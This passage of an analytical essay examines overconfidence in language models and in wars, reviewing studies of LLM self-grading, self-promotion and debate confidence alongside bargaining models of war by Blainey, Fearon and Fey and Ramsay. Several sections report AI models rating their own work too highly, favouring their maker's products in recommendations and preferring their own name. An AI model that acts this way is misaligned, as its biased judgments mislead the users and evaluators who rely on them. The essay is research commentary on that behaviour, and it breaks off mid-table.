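Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend moving a model's answer into the user's message before asking for its confidence. This improved calibration, but three of every four options in their main test were wrong, so almost anything that lowered confidence would have reduced the error. A model's confidence in the four options should add up to 100%. The total was between 198% and 315%, depending on the method, when the options appeared as the model's own answers. It was still between 135% and 243% when they appeared in the user's message, so the models remained overconfident.

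### Grading rivals' work

In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain which kinds of merchant pose a high or low risk to a payment network. Each model then marked all five explanations out of ten, including its own. Twenty-six payment professionals marked the same explanations without knowing which model wrote each one. The table shows the average marks, with the other models' average calculated from the published differences.

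| Model | Its own mark | Average from the other four | Average from the professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.08 | 9.39 | 8.88 |
| GPT-5.1 | 8.80 | 9.13 | 8.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.34 | 8.57 | 8.20 |
| Grok 4 | 9.08 | 8.37 | 8.05 |
| Perplexity Sonar | 8.52 | 8.31 | 7.73 |

GPT-5.1 and Claude marked themselves about 0.3 points below the average their rivals gave them, while Gemini and Grok marked themselves more than 0.7 points above it. Wang and colleagues call these differences self-evaluation bias. The measure mixes self-favouring with leniency, so it isn't a measure of overplacement. An otherwise accurate model that adds a point to every mark, including its own, will appear to favour itself, even though the extra points don't change how it ranks itself against the others.

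Leniency cancels out in the group average because every model marks every other. The models gave themselves 8.96 on average and each other 8.75. The same five explanations count equally in both averages, so the true marks would have the same average in each case. The five models therefore overplaced themselves by 0.21 points on average. For comparison, the professionals' highest and lowest averages were 1.15 points apart.

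The average hides differences between models. For one pair, GPT-5.1 and Claude, all four numbers are available if the professionals' marks count as the actual results. The professionals put GPT-5.1 0.07 points behind Claude. GPT-5.1 gave itself 8.80 and Claude 9.02, a gap of 0.22, so it underplaced itself by 0.15. The published differences imply that Claude gave GPT-5.1 about 8.80 and itself 9.08, so it overplaced itself by about 0.21. Claude therefore rated its own work too low by the measure Wang and colleagues use, but slightly too high relative to its closest rival. Both errors are small compared with the disagreement among the professionals, whose marks for each explanation had a standard deviation of about 0.7 or more.

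Gemini and Grok probably favoured themselves most. They gave themselves over a point more than the professionals gave them, while the models' marks overall were only 0.46 points above the professionals'. But Wang and colleagues report that Gemini and Grok were also generous to several other models, so some of that excess is general leniency.

When the researchers replaced the names with "Expert 1" to "Expert 5", the average overplacement fell only from 0.21 to 0.17. The models may have recognised their own style, or they may have favoured qualities that their own writing shares.

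These results come from one piece of writing per model on one subject, and the models' order depends on the measure used. Wang and colleagues also compared the models' risk rankings with four years of payment data. Claude's rankings fitted best, with a correlation of 0.77, followed by Gemini (0.69), Grok (0.61), GPT-5.1 (0.56) and Sonar (0.49). GPT-5.1, which the professionals placed a close second, came fourth on this measure, while Gemini moved from third to second. Under the published prompt, each judge also had to carry out ten rounds of marking and report the average and spread, so the small spreads may not come from ten separate replies.

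Even so, this is the best evidence here that some recent models rate themselves too highly against real competitors. It concerns finished work that the model can read, and a model has less information when it must predict how a rival will do on a future task.

### Favouring one's maker and one's name

In *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, Dubash and Friedler (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to recommend AI models for coding, mathematics, scientific reasoning and other purposes, then compared the rankings with benchmark results. Models ranked their own company's products an average of 0.2 positions higher than the benchmarks justified, equivalent to moving up one place in one ranking out of five. OpenAI's models did this most.

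This study has an actual ranking, so it can show that the recommendations were wrong. If a model's recommendations express its beliefs about quality, they show a small amount of overplacement, though of its company's products and not necessarily of the model itself. But a model could recommend its maker's products without believing they are better. Its information could also be out of date, since its training data covers its maker's earlier products and may miss a rival's latest release. Rankings alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

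Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, measured models' favouritism towards themselves without measuring performance. In the basic task, a model matched each word in a list of pleasant and unpleasant words with one of two names, such as GPT and Gemini. In ChatGPT's public interface, GPT-4o matched its own name with the pleasant words and the rival's with the unpleasant ones 90% of the time against Claude and 98% against Gemini. In the developers' interface, which doesn't tell the model what it is, the figures fell to 51% and 53%, about chance level.

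When the instructions identified GPT-4o as ChatGPT, it favoured GPT more than 90% of the time, but when they identified it as Claude or Gemini, it did so less than 1% of the time. Models even favoured "Kingo", a model that doesn't exist, when the instructions identified them as Kingo. The preference therefore can't come from knowing which model performs better.

The effect carried over to advice, though it was smaller. GPT-4o rated the safety of a medical chatbot on a seven-point scale. When it had the identity of ChatGPT, it gave 4.77 to a chatbot that ran on GPT and 4.61 to one that ran on Gemini. When it had the identity of Gemini, it gave 4.57 and 5.12. At least one of these orderings must be wrong. But the chatbots were fictional, so there is no true difference in safety to compare with the ratings, and the experiment shows favouritism but can't measure overplacement.

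A model that doesn't know which model it is can't favour itself by name. A test through the developers' interface, where the model may not be told its identity, may therefore miss overplacement that appears in the public product. Researchers should state the model's identity in the prompt and repeat the test with a false one.

### A guessing game against people and models

Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, used a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and the one closest to two thirds of the average wins. If the others choose at random, the average is about 50 and the best guess is 33. If the others have worked that out, the best guess is 22. Repeating this reasoning lowers the best guess towards 0, which is what players choose if all of them are perfectly rational and expect the others to be. A low guess therefore implies a high opinion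 of the opponents' reasoning.

Kim ran each of 28 models 50 times under each of three prompts, which described the opponents as humans, other AI models or "AI models like you". Twenty-one of the models guessed significantly lower against AI opponents than against people. Their median guess was 20 against people and 0 against both kinds of AI. Kim concludes that these models rank themselves as the most rational, followed by other AIs and then people.

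Judging by Kim's figures, the models' belief that people reason less thoroughly looks about right. Kim notes that people typically guess between 22 and 33. If the average falls in that range, the winning number is between 15 and 22, so 20 is a good guess.

The models seem to rate other models slightly too highly. The 21 models guessed 5.4 on average against other AIs, and the remaining seven had median guesses ranging from 0 to 50, with an average of 19. If all 28 had played each other, the average would have been about 9 and the winning number about 6. The twelve models that typically guessed 0 therefore overestimated their rivals, which is the opposite of what overplacement would require.

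The evidence that models rank themselves above other AIs is weak. Guesses averaged 3.7 against "AI models like you" and 5.4 against other AI models, but only eight of the 21 models had a lower median in the first case. A lower guess also doesn't imply that a model thinks it is better than its opponents, because a player who expects opponents to reason exactly as it does has more reason to guess 0 and would expect a tie.

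The study shows that most of these models expect to reason better than people, but not that this expectation is too high. To test for overplacement, Kim would have to ask each model how often it expected to win, then play its guesses against real people's.

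## How each form changes the chance of war

The mutual optimism account comes from *The Causes of War* (1973), in which the Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength". He thought most nations went to war with more optimism than the facts justified, and that the leaders on both sides expected to win. The idea was a heresy at the time, according to The Sydney Institute's *The Paradoxes of War*, but has since won favour. Blainey also held that peace returns once the combatants roughly agree on their relative strength, according to a Kirkus review published when the book came out.

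Disagreement alone doesn't explain why two sides fight. Both lose something by fighting, so both would be better off with a settlement that gave each about what it could expect to win. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) identifies when such a settlement exists, and its result can be used to show how each form of overconfidence changes the chance of war.

### The room for a peaceful split

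Two sides, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1, such as a territory they could divide. If they fight, the winner takes all of it, and the war costs them cA and cB, measured as shares of the prize's value. A believes it would win with probability wA, and B believes it would win with probability wB. On average, A expects to get wA − cA from fighting, so it should accept any share x of the prize that is at least that large. B gets the rest, 1 − x, and should accept if this is at least wB − cB. A split that suits both therefore has to satisfy

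wA − cA ≤ x ≤ 1 − wB + cB.

There is such a split only if the lower limit does not exceed the upper one, which means

wA + wB − 1 ≤ cA + cB.

The left side is excess optimism and the right side is the total cost of fighting. If both parties' beliefs are accurate, their estimated chances of winning add up to 1, so excess optimism is zero and any cost of fighting leaves room for a deal.

In Fearon's example, the prize is $100 and each side would pay $20 to fight. If each has an even chance of winning, war is worth $30 to each, and both prefer any split that gives each side between $30 and $70. If each is certain of victory, war is worth $80 to each, and no division of $100 can give them both that much. The limit is 70% each, where war is worth $50 to each side and only an even split is acceptable to both.

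Fearon points out that the costs of war are relative to the stakes, so a side that cares little about the prize has high costs even if it expects few losses. The same two rivals, with the same armies and optimism, might therefore have room for a deal over a minor border post but none over a capital city. He also assumes that neither side likes gambling. If both dislike it, each will accept a deal somewhat worse than the average outcome it expects from war, which leaves more room for a deal.

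### What each form does to the sum

To see where wA and wB come from, suppose that strength is a single number and that each side compares its own with its rival's. Its believed chance of winning is then

w = Φ((believed own strength − believed rival strength) / s),

where Φ(z) is again the share of a normal curve below z, and s is the standard deviation of the side's uncertainty. Part of this uncertainty comes from poor knowledge of the two armies and part from the luck of battle. If the two parts are unrelated, s² is the sum of their variances, so even a side with perfect intelligence would have some uncertainty left. A side is overprecise if its s is too small.

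Suppose both sides really have a strength of 10 and s should be 2. The table shows what happens if both make the same error.

| Error on both sides | Own strength | Rival's strength | s | Chance each gives itself | Excess optimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 2 | 50% | 0 |
| Overrates both armies | 12 | 12 | 2 | 50% | 0 |
| Overrates only its own | 11 | 10 | 2 | 69% | 0.38 |
| Underrates only the rival's | 10 | 9 | 2 | 69% | 0.38 |
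| Overprecision only | 10 | 10 | 1 | 50% | 0 |
| Overrates its own, and overprecision | 11 | 10 | 1 | 84% | 0.68 |
| Overrates only the rival's | 10 | 11 | 2 | 31% | −0.38 |

Overestimation alone doesn't change how likely a side thinks it is to win. If a side overrates both armies by two points, it overestimates itself, but the two errors cancel. If it overrates only its own army by one point, it becomes too hopeful, but it also overplaces itself by one point. It would be just as hopeful if it had judged its own army correctly and underrated the enemy's by one point.

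However, overestimation can affect the cost side of the inequality. A government that overrates its army may expect a short war with low costs, even if it overrates the enemy's army too. Suppose that excess optimism is 0.3 and the true costs add up to 0.4, so a deal is possible. If each government expects its own costs to be 0.1 instead of 0.2, the total falls to 0.2 and no split satisfies them both. Underestimating costs can't cause a war on its own, because without excess optimism even a small expected cost leaves room for a deal.

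Overplacement directly raises each side's estimate of its chance of winning. In the table, each side sees itself ahead by one point, or half a unit of uncertainty, and gives itself a 69% chance. The two chances sum to 1.38, an excess of 0.38. In Fearon's example, where the costs total 0.4, that excess would leave only splits between about $49 and $51 acceptable to both sides.

The result extends to unequal rivals. Each side's believed lead is its actual lead plus its overplacement. A's actual lead is B's actual deficit, so the actual leads cancel when the two beliefs are added. If both sides have the same s, excess optimism is therefore positive exactly when their overplacements add up to more than zero. If one side overplaces itself and the other underplaces itself by at least as much, there is no mutual optimism.

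The same amount of overplacement matters less between unequal rivals. If A is four points ahead and each side overplaces itself by one, A thinks it is five points ahead and gives itself a 99% chance of winning, while B thinks it is three points behind and gives itself 7%. These chances sum to 1.06, an excess of only 0.06. This agrees with Blainey's claim, as Kirkus Reviews reports it, that a clear preponderance of power does more to prevent war than a balance.

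### Overprecision as a multiplier

If two rivals are equal, overprecision alone leaves each expecting a 50% chance of winning, because neither sees a lead for either side. If they are unequal and agree on the gap, overprecision only makes both more confident that the stronger side would win. With a one-point lead, the stronger side puts its chance of winning at 69% and the weaker side puts its own at 31%. If both halve their uncertainty, these estimates become 84% and 16%. The stronger side will demand a larger share, but the weaker side will concede it, so the room for a deal doesn't shrink.

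Overprecision matters more if each side already thinks it is ahead. When two rivals each see a one-point lead, halving s raises each side's confidence from 69% to 84% and the excess from 0.38 to 0.68. In Fearon's example, each would now want at least $64 of the $100. If s falls to almost nothing, each side becomes nearly certain of even the smallest lead it sees, and the excess approaches 1.

But overprecision also makes cautious rivals more cautious. If two rivals each think they are a point behind, halving their uncertainty lowers each one's estimated chance of winning from 31% to 16%, which widens the room for a deal. In the unequal case above, where A is really four points ahead, halving both sides' uncertainty reduces the excess from 0.06 to about 0.001, because both become surer that A would win.

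When only one side is overprecise, the room for a deal shrinks if that side is the stronger one and grows if it is the weaker one. If both sides agree that A leads by a point but only A halves its uncertainty, A puts its chance of winning at 84% and B puts its own at 31%, an excess of 0.15. If only B halves its uncertainty, the estimates are 69% and 16%, and the excess is −0.15.

These examples fix each side's estimate of the gap in advance, but real estimates contain chance errors. Suppose that two equal rivals misjudge the gap independently, with errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of half a unit of uncertainty. If both allow properly for these errors, excess optimism will exceed 0.4, making a deal impossible, in about 6% of their disputes. If both assume half as much uncertainty as they should, it will exceed 0.4 in 18%. Deals become impossible three times as often,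 even though neither side overplaces itself on average. In each dispute where this happens, the two sides' chance errors add up to overplacement, and overprecision stops them from discounting it.

*QuantSightBench* found that GPT-5.4's forecasting ranges were about 70% as wide as they needed to be. If two equal rivals relied on advice with ranges that narrow, and each saw itself half a unit ahead, each would put its chance of winning at 76% instead of 69%, and the excess would be 0.52 instead of 0.38. The larger excess would rule out a deal in Fearon's example. These figures are only illustrative, because the ranges were for quantities such as a silver deficit, and part of their shortfall came from mistaken central estimates.

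### Mutual pessimism

Moore and Healy's theory implies that both sides will often underplace themselves, the opposite of what the mutual optimism account requires. If both find war harder than they expected, each should overrate its rival by more than it overrates itself and expect to lose.

Suppose two armies judge their readiness as the quiz taker judged her score, with the same prior expectation and variances. If both are at 1 out of 10, each estimates 1.8 for itself and 2.6 for the other, as she did. Each army's belief about the gap has a variance of 2 + 2 − 2²/10 = 3.6. If the readier army always wins, each puts its own chance of winning at Φ(−0.8/√3.6), or about 34%, and excess optimism is −0.33. If both armies are at 9 instead, each puts its chance at 66%, and excess optimism is +0.33.

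The disagreement in the second case comes from private information rather than bias. Fearon considers such information the only fully rational source of conflicting estimates. The theory therefore predicts that mutual optimism is most likely after both sides' preparations have gone better than expected.

Some of the human evidence for pessimism is stronger than the model predicts. The students who gave themselves a 6% chance of winning a quiz on Amazonian plants had an excess optimism of 0.06 + 0.06 − 1 = −0.88. Moore and Healy also cite experiments in which a deadline applied equally to a buyer and a seller, and each thought it would hurt them and help the other. A harsh winter or difficult terrain might have a similar effect on two armies. Experience has the opposite effect. New drivers, who find driving difficult, think they are worse than average, while experienced drivers think they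 are better, so a confident professional army may be more prone to overplacement than a newly raised one.

The optimism of the leaders Blainey studied doesn't contradict the theory. Disputes in which both sides expect to lose tend to end in a settlement, so they don't appear in a history of wars. A historian who looked only at wars would find mostly optimists, even if mutual pessimism were more common. According to The Sydney Institute, Blainey argued that disunity at home makes leaders less optimistic and less likely to choose war.

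The theory also explains little about rivals with no relevant experience. Like the students before a quiz, they should expect neither side to have an advantage. Governments judge their chances before they fight, so misplacement of this kind would have to come from experience in earlier wars, exercises or mobilisation.

### How far the simple model holds

An article from the Hoover Institution lists seven factors that Blainey thought went into a nation's judgment of military strength. They include the ability to apply force in the chosen zone of war, the likely behaviour of outside nations, unity at home and on the enemy's side, the economy's capacity to sustain the war, and memories of earlier suffering. Two sides could agree on every factor but disagree about overall strength because they weigh the factors differently. Suppose that A leads B by one unit of uncertainty in equipment and trails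 by one in national unity. If A gives equipment three quarters of the weight and B gives unity three quarters, each sees itself half a unit ahead and puts its chance of winning at 69%. Testing their estimates of each factor separately would reveal no overplacement.

Fearon attributes such disagreements to the world's complexity, which capable analysts may handle differently. He distinguishes them from emotional bias, such as the belief that one's own soldiers are braver than the enemy's, which is a clear example of overplacement. He notes that scholars usually read Blainey as a rationalist, but that Blainey blamed mutual optimism on "moods which cannot be grounded in fact".

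Treating war as a single lottery for the whole prize exaggerates the effect of optimism if less is at stake. If winning rather than losing changes a side's share by only m, the condition becomes m(wA + wB − 1) ≤ cA + cB. When half the prize is at stake, an excess of 0.68 counts as only 0.34, though the costs of such a war may also be lower.

Overprecision also slows what the sides learn from the fighting once a war begins. Suppose a government believes it is two points ahead, with a variance of 4, and a battle then indicates, with the same variance, that it is two points behind. It should conclude that the sides are level. If it wrongly believes its first estimate had a variance of 1, it gives the battle a weight of only 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, and still thinks it is 1.2 points ahead. Overprecision might therefore prolong a war even if it did little to start it. In the model, beliefs also stay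 fixed before the war, although a rival's willingness to fight is evidence of its strength.

Finally, rivals can miss a deal that exists. Fearon argues that leaders have an incentive to exaggerate their strength or resolve to get better terms, so a side may demand too much because it doesn't believe a truthful warning. Powell (2006) studies commitment problems, in which a large, rapid shift in power can lead to war. A state that expects to grow weaker may fight now because its rival can't credibly promise to honour today's terms later. This can happen even when both sides agree exactly on their chances, so it doesn't require any of the three forms of overconfidence.

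### Experiments on confidence and aggression

Political scientist Dominic Johnson has done much of the experimental work linking overconfidence to war. In *Dead Certain*, Johnson, McDermott and colleagues (2012) describe their 2006 wargames, in which people at networked computers played political leaders in a dispute. Men were overconfident about their chances of success, while women were not, and more overconfident players were more likely to attack.

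By the definitions used here, overrating one's chance of success is overestimation. But in a contest that chance depends on the opponent, so players could also overrate it because of overplacement, or because of overprecision about a real lead. The researchers couldn't tell which error led to the attacks from a probability of success alone. They would have had to ask for separate estimates of both players' strength and for the uncertainty around them. Johnson and McDermott's team also acknowledges that the players may simply have been trying to win a game.

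An experiment they published in 2012 used more realistic decisions. In 2007, 130 men at the University of California, Santa Barbara, imagined that they were the American president facing a hijacked airliner, a resurgent Taliban in Afghanistan and a possible coup in Latin America. For each crisis, they chose to concede, negotiate or attack, and rated from 0 to 10 how likely their choice was to succeed. More confident participants chose more aggressive policies, as did more conservative ones.

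The experiment measured confidence but can't show overconfidence, because the crises were fictional and there was no true chance of success to compare with the ratings, as the researchers point out. Each man also rated only the policy he had chosen. The result could mean that confident people attack, that people who favour attack believe it works, or that choosing a drastic option makes people talk up its prospects. Nobody estimated the opponent's confidence either, so the experiment can't show mutual optimism.

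The historical record is similarly ambiguous. *Fortune Favours the Bold* (Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman, 2011) cites research which found that states lost between a quarter and a half of the wars they started since 1500, and most of those they started since 1945. But a state that attacks whenever it has at least a 60% chance of winning should lose up to 40% of the time, so the figure for wars since 1500 is consistent with sound judgment. Even a state that expects to lose may fight rationally if the settlement on offer is bad enough. Researchers could infer overconfidence from these figures only if they knew what chances the attackers had given themselves.

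Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman built a simulation that might explain why overconfidence persists. It begins with 50 states on a grid of 900 provinces. Each state knows its rivals' true resources but multiplies its own by a fixed confidence factor, which is above 1 for overconfident states. It attacks the neighbour it is most likely to beat, as long as it thinks the odds are better than even, and gains one province if it wins. An overconfident state's error is therefore both overestimation and overplacement. The simulation leaves out overprecision, because every state knows exactly how the ratio of resources translates into a chance of winning.

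Overconfident states came to dominate, though those that overrated their resources by very large factors did badly. In one typical run, the winning strategy overrated its own resources about fourfold. Overconfident states lost many wars, but they fought so many that some won several in a row and grew. They also joined more often in attacks on weak states that had to divide their defences. The advantage of overconfidence grew if states attacked only when they judged their odds to be much better than even, because unbiased states then passed up fights they would probably have won. If states attacked at worse than even odds, underconfidence did better.

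The simulation shows that overplacement can benefit the state that has it, but it doesn't test the mutual optimism account. Its states can't offer each other a settlement, so one side's belief that it would win is enough to start a war. The simulation also lets states misjudge only themselves, which the researchers justify with studies in which people overrate themselves but judge others without bias. On hard quizzes, however, Moore and Healy's students overrated others more than themselves. States that judged their neighbours that way would attack less often than unbiased ones.

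## Whether both sides stay optimistic when they see the other is willing to fight

The bargaining examples so far fix each side's estimate of its chances before the crisis begins. In a real crisis, each government also sees how its rival behaves. A rival that refuses to back down probably has favorable information about its own army, which means the other side's chances are worse than it thought. Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, argue that rational governments would revise their estimates in response until they no longer both expected to gain from war. If so, mutual optimism can't cause rational governments to fight.

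### Why a willing opponent is bad news

In one example, Alice and Bob each roll a die, see only their own number, and decide whether to bet that theirs is higher. If both agree to bet, the winner gains one point and the loser loses one, and both also lose a further amount of less than a sixth of a point. If either declines, nothing happens.

Suppose Alice rolls a 4 and ignores what she might learn from Bob's decision. Bob's number is lower in three cases out of six and higher in two, so she expects to gain 3/6 − 2/6 = 1/6 of a point, which is more than the cost. She would therefore bet on a 4, 5 or 6, and so would Bob if he reasoned the same way. They would play a quarter of the time, each expecting to gain, although the cost means they always lose points between them.

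But if Bob bets only on a 4 or higher, Alice can't win with a 4. A 5 beats a 4, ties with a 5 and loses to a 6, so it breaks even before the cost and loses money after it. She should bet only on a 6. Bob can work this out too, so he should also bet only on a 6. Then whenever they both bet, they tie and still pay the cost, so neither should ever bet, whatever they roll.

Fey and Ramsay prove a similar result for crises. They consider every situation the two sides might be in, including the quality of both armies, their plans and their allies. In each situation, A and B have true chances of winning, wA and wB, which add up to 1. The costs of war, cA and cB, and A's share of a settlement, x, are as in the bargaining model. Let W be the set of situations in which they would fight. If both are willing to fight in W, then on average over those situations

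wA − cA ≥ x and wB − cB ≥ 1 − x.

Adding these gives wA + wB − 1 ≥ cA + cB. The left side is zero, so war would have to cost nothing. The proof depends on four premises:

- Both sides start with the same probabilities for every situation and come to differ only because they receive different information. Economists call this a common prior. Without it, the two sides could average over W with different weights, and their expected chances of winning would no longer have to add up to 1.
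- Each side draws every conclusion its information allows, including conclusions from silence. If a government knows that its spies would have reported a mobilisation, it learns something when they report nothing.
- War is a public event. Both sides know when it is about to happen, so each can ask what its chances are given that the other has chosen to fight.
- War needs both sides' consent. If one side stands firm, the other can still choose the settlement, and nothing they do in the crisis changes its terms.

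The argument builds on a 1976 result by Robert Aumann. If two people start with the same prior, and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge (each knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on), those probabilities must be equal. Economists used similar reasoning to show that rational traders can't both knowingly expect to gain from a purely speculative trade. Fey and Ramsay extend the argument to cases where the alternative to war is also uncertain.

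Fey and Ramsay's theorem that mutual optimism can't cause war still holds if leaders ignore bad news or are too inattentive to notice it. But it requires leaders to meet certain conditions in how they process information, and mutual optimism can cause war when those conditions are violated. Whether the theorem applies to real governments therefore depends on which mistakes their leaders make.

### Whether one side can insist on peace

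Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, reject the fourth premise, which allows a government to impose peace terms on an opponent that would rather fight. In reality, a country can't stop an invasion by choosing to negotiate. Fey and Ramsay had defended the premise by arguing that if either side could start a war alone, only one side's optimism would matter, so the optimism would not need to be mutual.

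Slantchev and Tarar argue that the standard bargaining model avoids this problem. In that model, B offers A a share of the prize, and A either accepts or fights. A knows whether it is strong or weak, but B doesn't. Suppose A would win 70% of the time if strong and 40% if weak, B thinks the two equally likely, and war costs each side 10% of the prize's value. A strong A accepts a share of 60% or more, and a weak A accepts 30% or more.

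B can offer 0.6, which A always accepts, and keep 0.4. Or it can offer 0.3. A weak A accepts and leaves B with 0.7, while a strong A fights and leaves B with an average of 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. The low offer is worth 0.45 on average, so B takes the risk, and war follows whenever A is strong. In general, B makes the low offer if its probability that A is strong is no higher than

k = (pS − pW) / (pS − pW + cA + cB),

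where pS and pW are A's chances of winning when strong and when weak. Here k is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. Slantchev and Tarar call B optimistic when its probability is below this threshold, and they call A optimistic when it is strong. By these definitions, war happens exactly when both are optimistic. It is also a mutual act, because B could have made the generous offer and A could have accepted the low one.

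This takes less optimism than the bargaining inequality requires. Suppose a strong A puts its chance of winning at 70% and B puts its own at 45%. These add up to 1.15, and the excess of 0.15 is less than the total cost of war, 0.2. Any split giving A between 0.60 and 0.65 would be better for both than the war each expects, but they fight because B gambled on getting better terms.

*Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (Fey and Ramsay, 2011) concludes that when either side can choose to fight, mutual optimism is neither always necessary nor always sufficient for war. This seems to contradict Slantchev and Tarar, who define optimism differently. In their 2007 article, Fey and Ramsay count a side as optimistic only if it expects more from war than from a settlement. In the example, B expects 0.35 from war and would get 0.40 from the generous offer, so the war comes from A's optimism alone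 by this definition, but from mutual optimism by Slantchev and Tarar's.

Researchers also disagree about what happens after A refuses. The refusal shows that A is strong, so both sides now agree that it would win 70% of the time, and any share for A between 0.6 and 0.8 would suit both. But the model doesn't let B make a second offer, and Fey and Ramsay object that such wars happen because its rules lock the players in. If B always raised its offer after a refusal, though, a weak A would refuse too and B would learn nothing, which weakens the objection. Refusal is informative only if it carries some risk of war, so Slantchev and Tarar count costly signalling, in which a state deliberately risks war to show that it means what it says, as another way for optimism to lead to war.

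A rival's refusal to back down may also be ambiguous. Chicago Policy Review's *Causes of War* describes research in which Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub treat secret alliances as a rational source of mutual optimism. A state that doesn't know about its rival's ally will overrate its own chances without being biased. The rival's refusal is a clue that it has an ally, but it could also mean that the rival is bluffing or cares more about the prize.

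### How overprecision keeps both sides optimistic

Even if the fourth premise held, overconfidence would undermine the first, that both sides have a common prior. Two governments that are each too sure of their own intelligence reports disagree about how reliable those reports are, so their priors differ. Each can then know exactly what the other believes and still disagree.

Suppose two armies are equally strong. Each government starts with no view of the balance and estimates its lead over the other with an error variance of 2. The luck of battle adds another 2, making the total variance 4, so s is 2, as in the earlier examples. Each estimate happens to be one point too favourable, so each government puts its chance of winning at 69%. Suppose also that a government's willingness to fight reveals its estimate exactly. In practice it reveals less, just as Bob's bet shows only that he rolled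 at least a 4.

A's new estimate of its lead is an average of the two estimates, with each weighted by the inverse of the variance that A attributes to it. Since B's estimate is that A is one point behind, the result is

(1/vA − 1/vB) / (1/vA + 1/vB),

where vA and vB are the variances A believes its own estimate and B's to have. B does the same calculation from its side. The table gives the results for four sets of beliefs.

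| What each side believes | Chance it gives itself at first | Lead it sees after learning the rival's estimate | Chance it then gives itself | Excess optimism then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both estimates have a variance of 2 (true) | 69% | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| Its own has 0.5, the rival's has 2 | 74% | 0.6 | 65% | 0.30 |
| Both have 0.5 | 74% | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| Both have 2, but the rival overrates itself by one point | 69% | 0.5 | 61% | 0.23 |

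Fey and Ramsay's argument implies that governments that judge both estimates correctly give up their optimism entirely, whether their original one-point leads came from bad luck or from a habit of overrating themselves. A government that overplaces itself but trusts its rival's estimate as much as its own will stop believing it is ahead when it sees that the rival disagrees.

In the second row, each government thinks its own error is half as large as it really is, so it gives its own estimate four times the weight of the rival's and still sees a lead of 0.6 points. If war costs each side a tenth of the prize, the remaining excess of 0.30 rules out a deal. The third row shows that overprecision alone doesn't cause this. Governments that are equally overprecise about both estimates give them equal weight and conclude that they are evenly matched. Both sides stay optimistic only if each trusts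 its own information over its rival's more than the facts justify. That is overprecision about one's own estimate, but also a kind of overplacement, since each government overrates how much more it knows than its rival, though not necessarily how much stronger its military is.

In the last row, each government knows that its rival tends to overrate itself by a point, but doesn't suspect itself of the same thing. It corrects the rival's estimate and leaves its own alone, so some optimism remains here too, even though both governments are right about the variances. Slantchev and Tarar describe an extreme version, in which a leader is convinced that his army is superior and that his opponent can't see it. Nothing she does will change his mind, and he takes her willingness to fight only as a sign that she needs to be taught a lesson. They regard this as a possible explanation of war, though not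 a rationalist one.

### The case for each form

People often attribute wars, strikes and lawsuits to overplacement, and excessive stock trading to overprecision. Moore and Healy (2008) don't make this distinction.

People usually blame overprecision for trading because a rational investor should wonder why someone else wants to sell. If she buys anyway because she disagrees about the price, the argument goes, she must be too sure of her own information. Fey and Ramsay's dice game uses the same reasoning, so if it makes overprecision the likely cause of trading, it should also make overprecision the likely cause of war. A government that trusts its own reports too much will pay too little attention to what it could learn from its rival's willingness to fight.

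Overprecision only magnifies an advantage that each side already thinks it has. Overplacement consistently makes each side think it is ahead, while chance errors do so only some of the time. Overplacement can also survive on its own when each side sees that the other is willing to fight, if each recognizes the other's bias but not its own. The argument for overplacement is strongest when rivals disagree about something like their soldiers' courage, which spies can't easily measure and which each side may have viewed the same way for generations.

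Schub's *Are You Certain?* provides some direct evidence that overprecision matters in war. He concludes that being more certain about an opponent's military strength makes peace more likely when the certainty is warranted, as bargaining models predict, but not when it comes from overprecision. He measured certainty in declassified documents about Cold War crises involving the United States. He argues that overprecision is most likely when the people who oversee diplomacy have no part in making the estimates, or when leaders have no combat experience. The point about diplomats fits the argument above, because they deal with the rival directly and are probably best placed to notice how willing it is to fight.

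These documents show how sure American officials were, but not how often they were right, so Schub has to infer overprecision from how they reached their estimates. The documents also cover only one side of each crisis, while mutual optimism depends on both.

*The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) studied overconfidence in about 2,000 national security officials. Friedman defines overconfidence as consistently assigning too much certainty to one's judgments, which is closest to overprecision, and writes that many scholars see it as a source of instability in international politics. He found that it was widespread among the officials. Two minutes of training significantly reduced it, but he writes that most national security bureaucracies don't systematically collect the data they would need to find and correct such errors. The study shows that people who advise on war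 tend to be too certain, but not that they overrate their own country's chances or that the training would affect their advice in a crisis.

Experiments on trading give less support to overprecision. Magnani and Oprea tested the no-trade theorems in the laboratory and found that overconfidence did not drive trade in their setting. People can also trade because they don't think through what the other person's offer implies, like the version of Alice who bets on a 4. She knows her own number exactly, so she isn't overprecise about anything she has observed, but she fails to consider why Bob agreed to play. Two governments could go to war for the same reason, and a study that measured only their confidence intervals would miss it.

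*Overconfidence and Market Performance*, another laboratory study, reports that a measure of overconfidence based on traders' beliefs agreed closely with one based on how they valued the asset, but not with one based on the profit rank they expected. The traders who were surest of their information were therefore not reliably the ones who expected to beat the others. If governments are similar, many of them may be overprecise without believing that their information is better than the other side's, which is the belief that keeps both sides optimistic in the example.

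### Debates between language models

The closest test of these ideas on language models is Prasad and Nguyen's (2025) *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, which ran 60 debates between pairs of different models on six policy questions. The ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, date from 2024 and early 2025 and are now several generations old. Each debate had an opening, a rebuttal and a closing speech, and after each speech the models privately gave their chance of winning from 0 to 100. Both models wrote their openings at the same time, so they gave their first estimates before seeing any of the opponent's arguments.

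The researchers then ran three versions in which models debated identical copies of themselves. All three prompts described the opponent as equally capable. One also stated that the chance of winning was exactly 50%. In another, each model could see the other's estimates. The table gives the average estimates and the excess optimism calculated from them.

| Debate | Opening estimate | Closing estimate | Opening excess | Closing excess | Both sides above 75% at the end |
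|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% | 0.46 | 0.67 | 61.7% |
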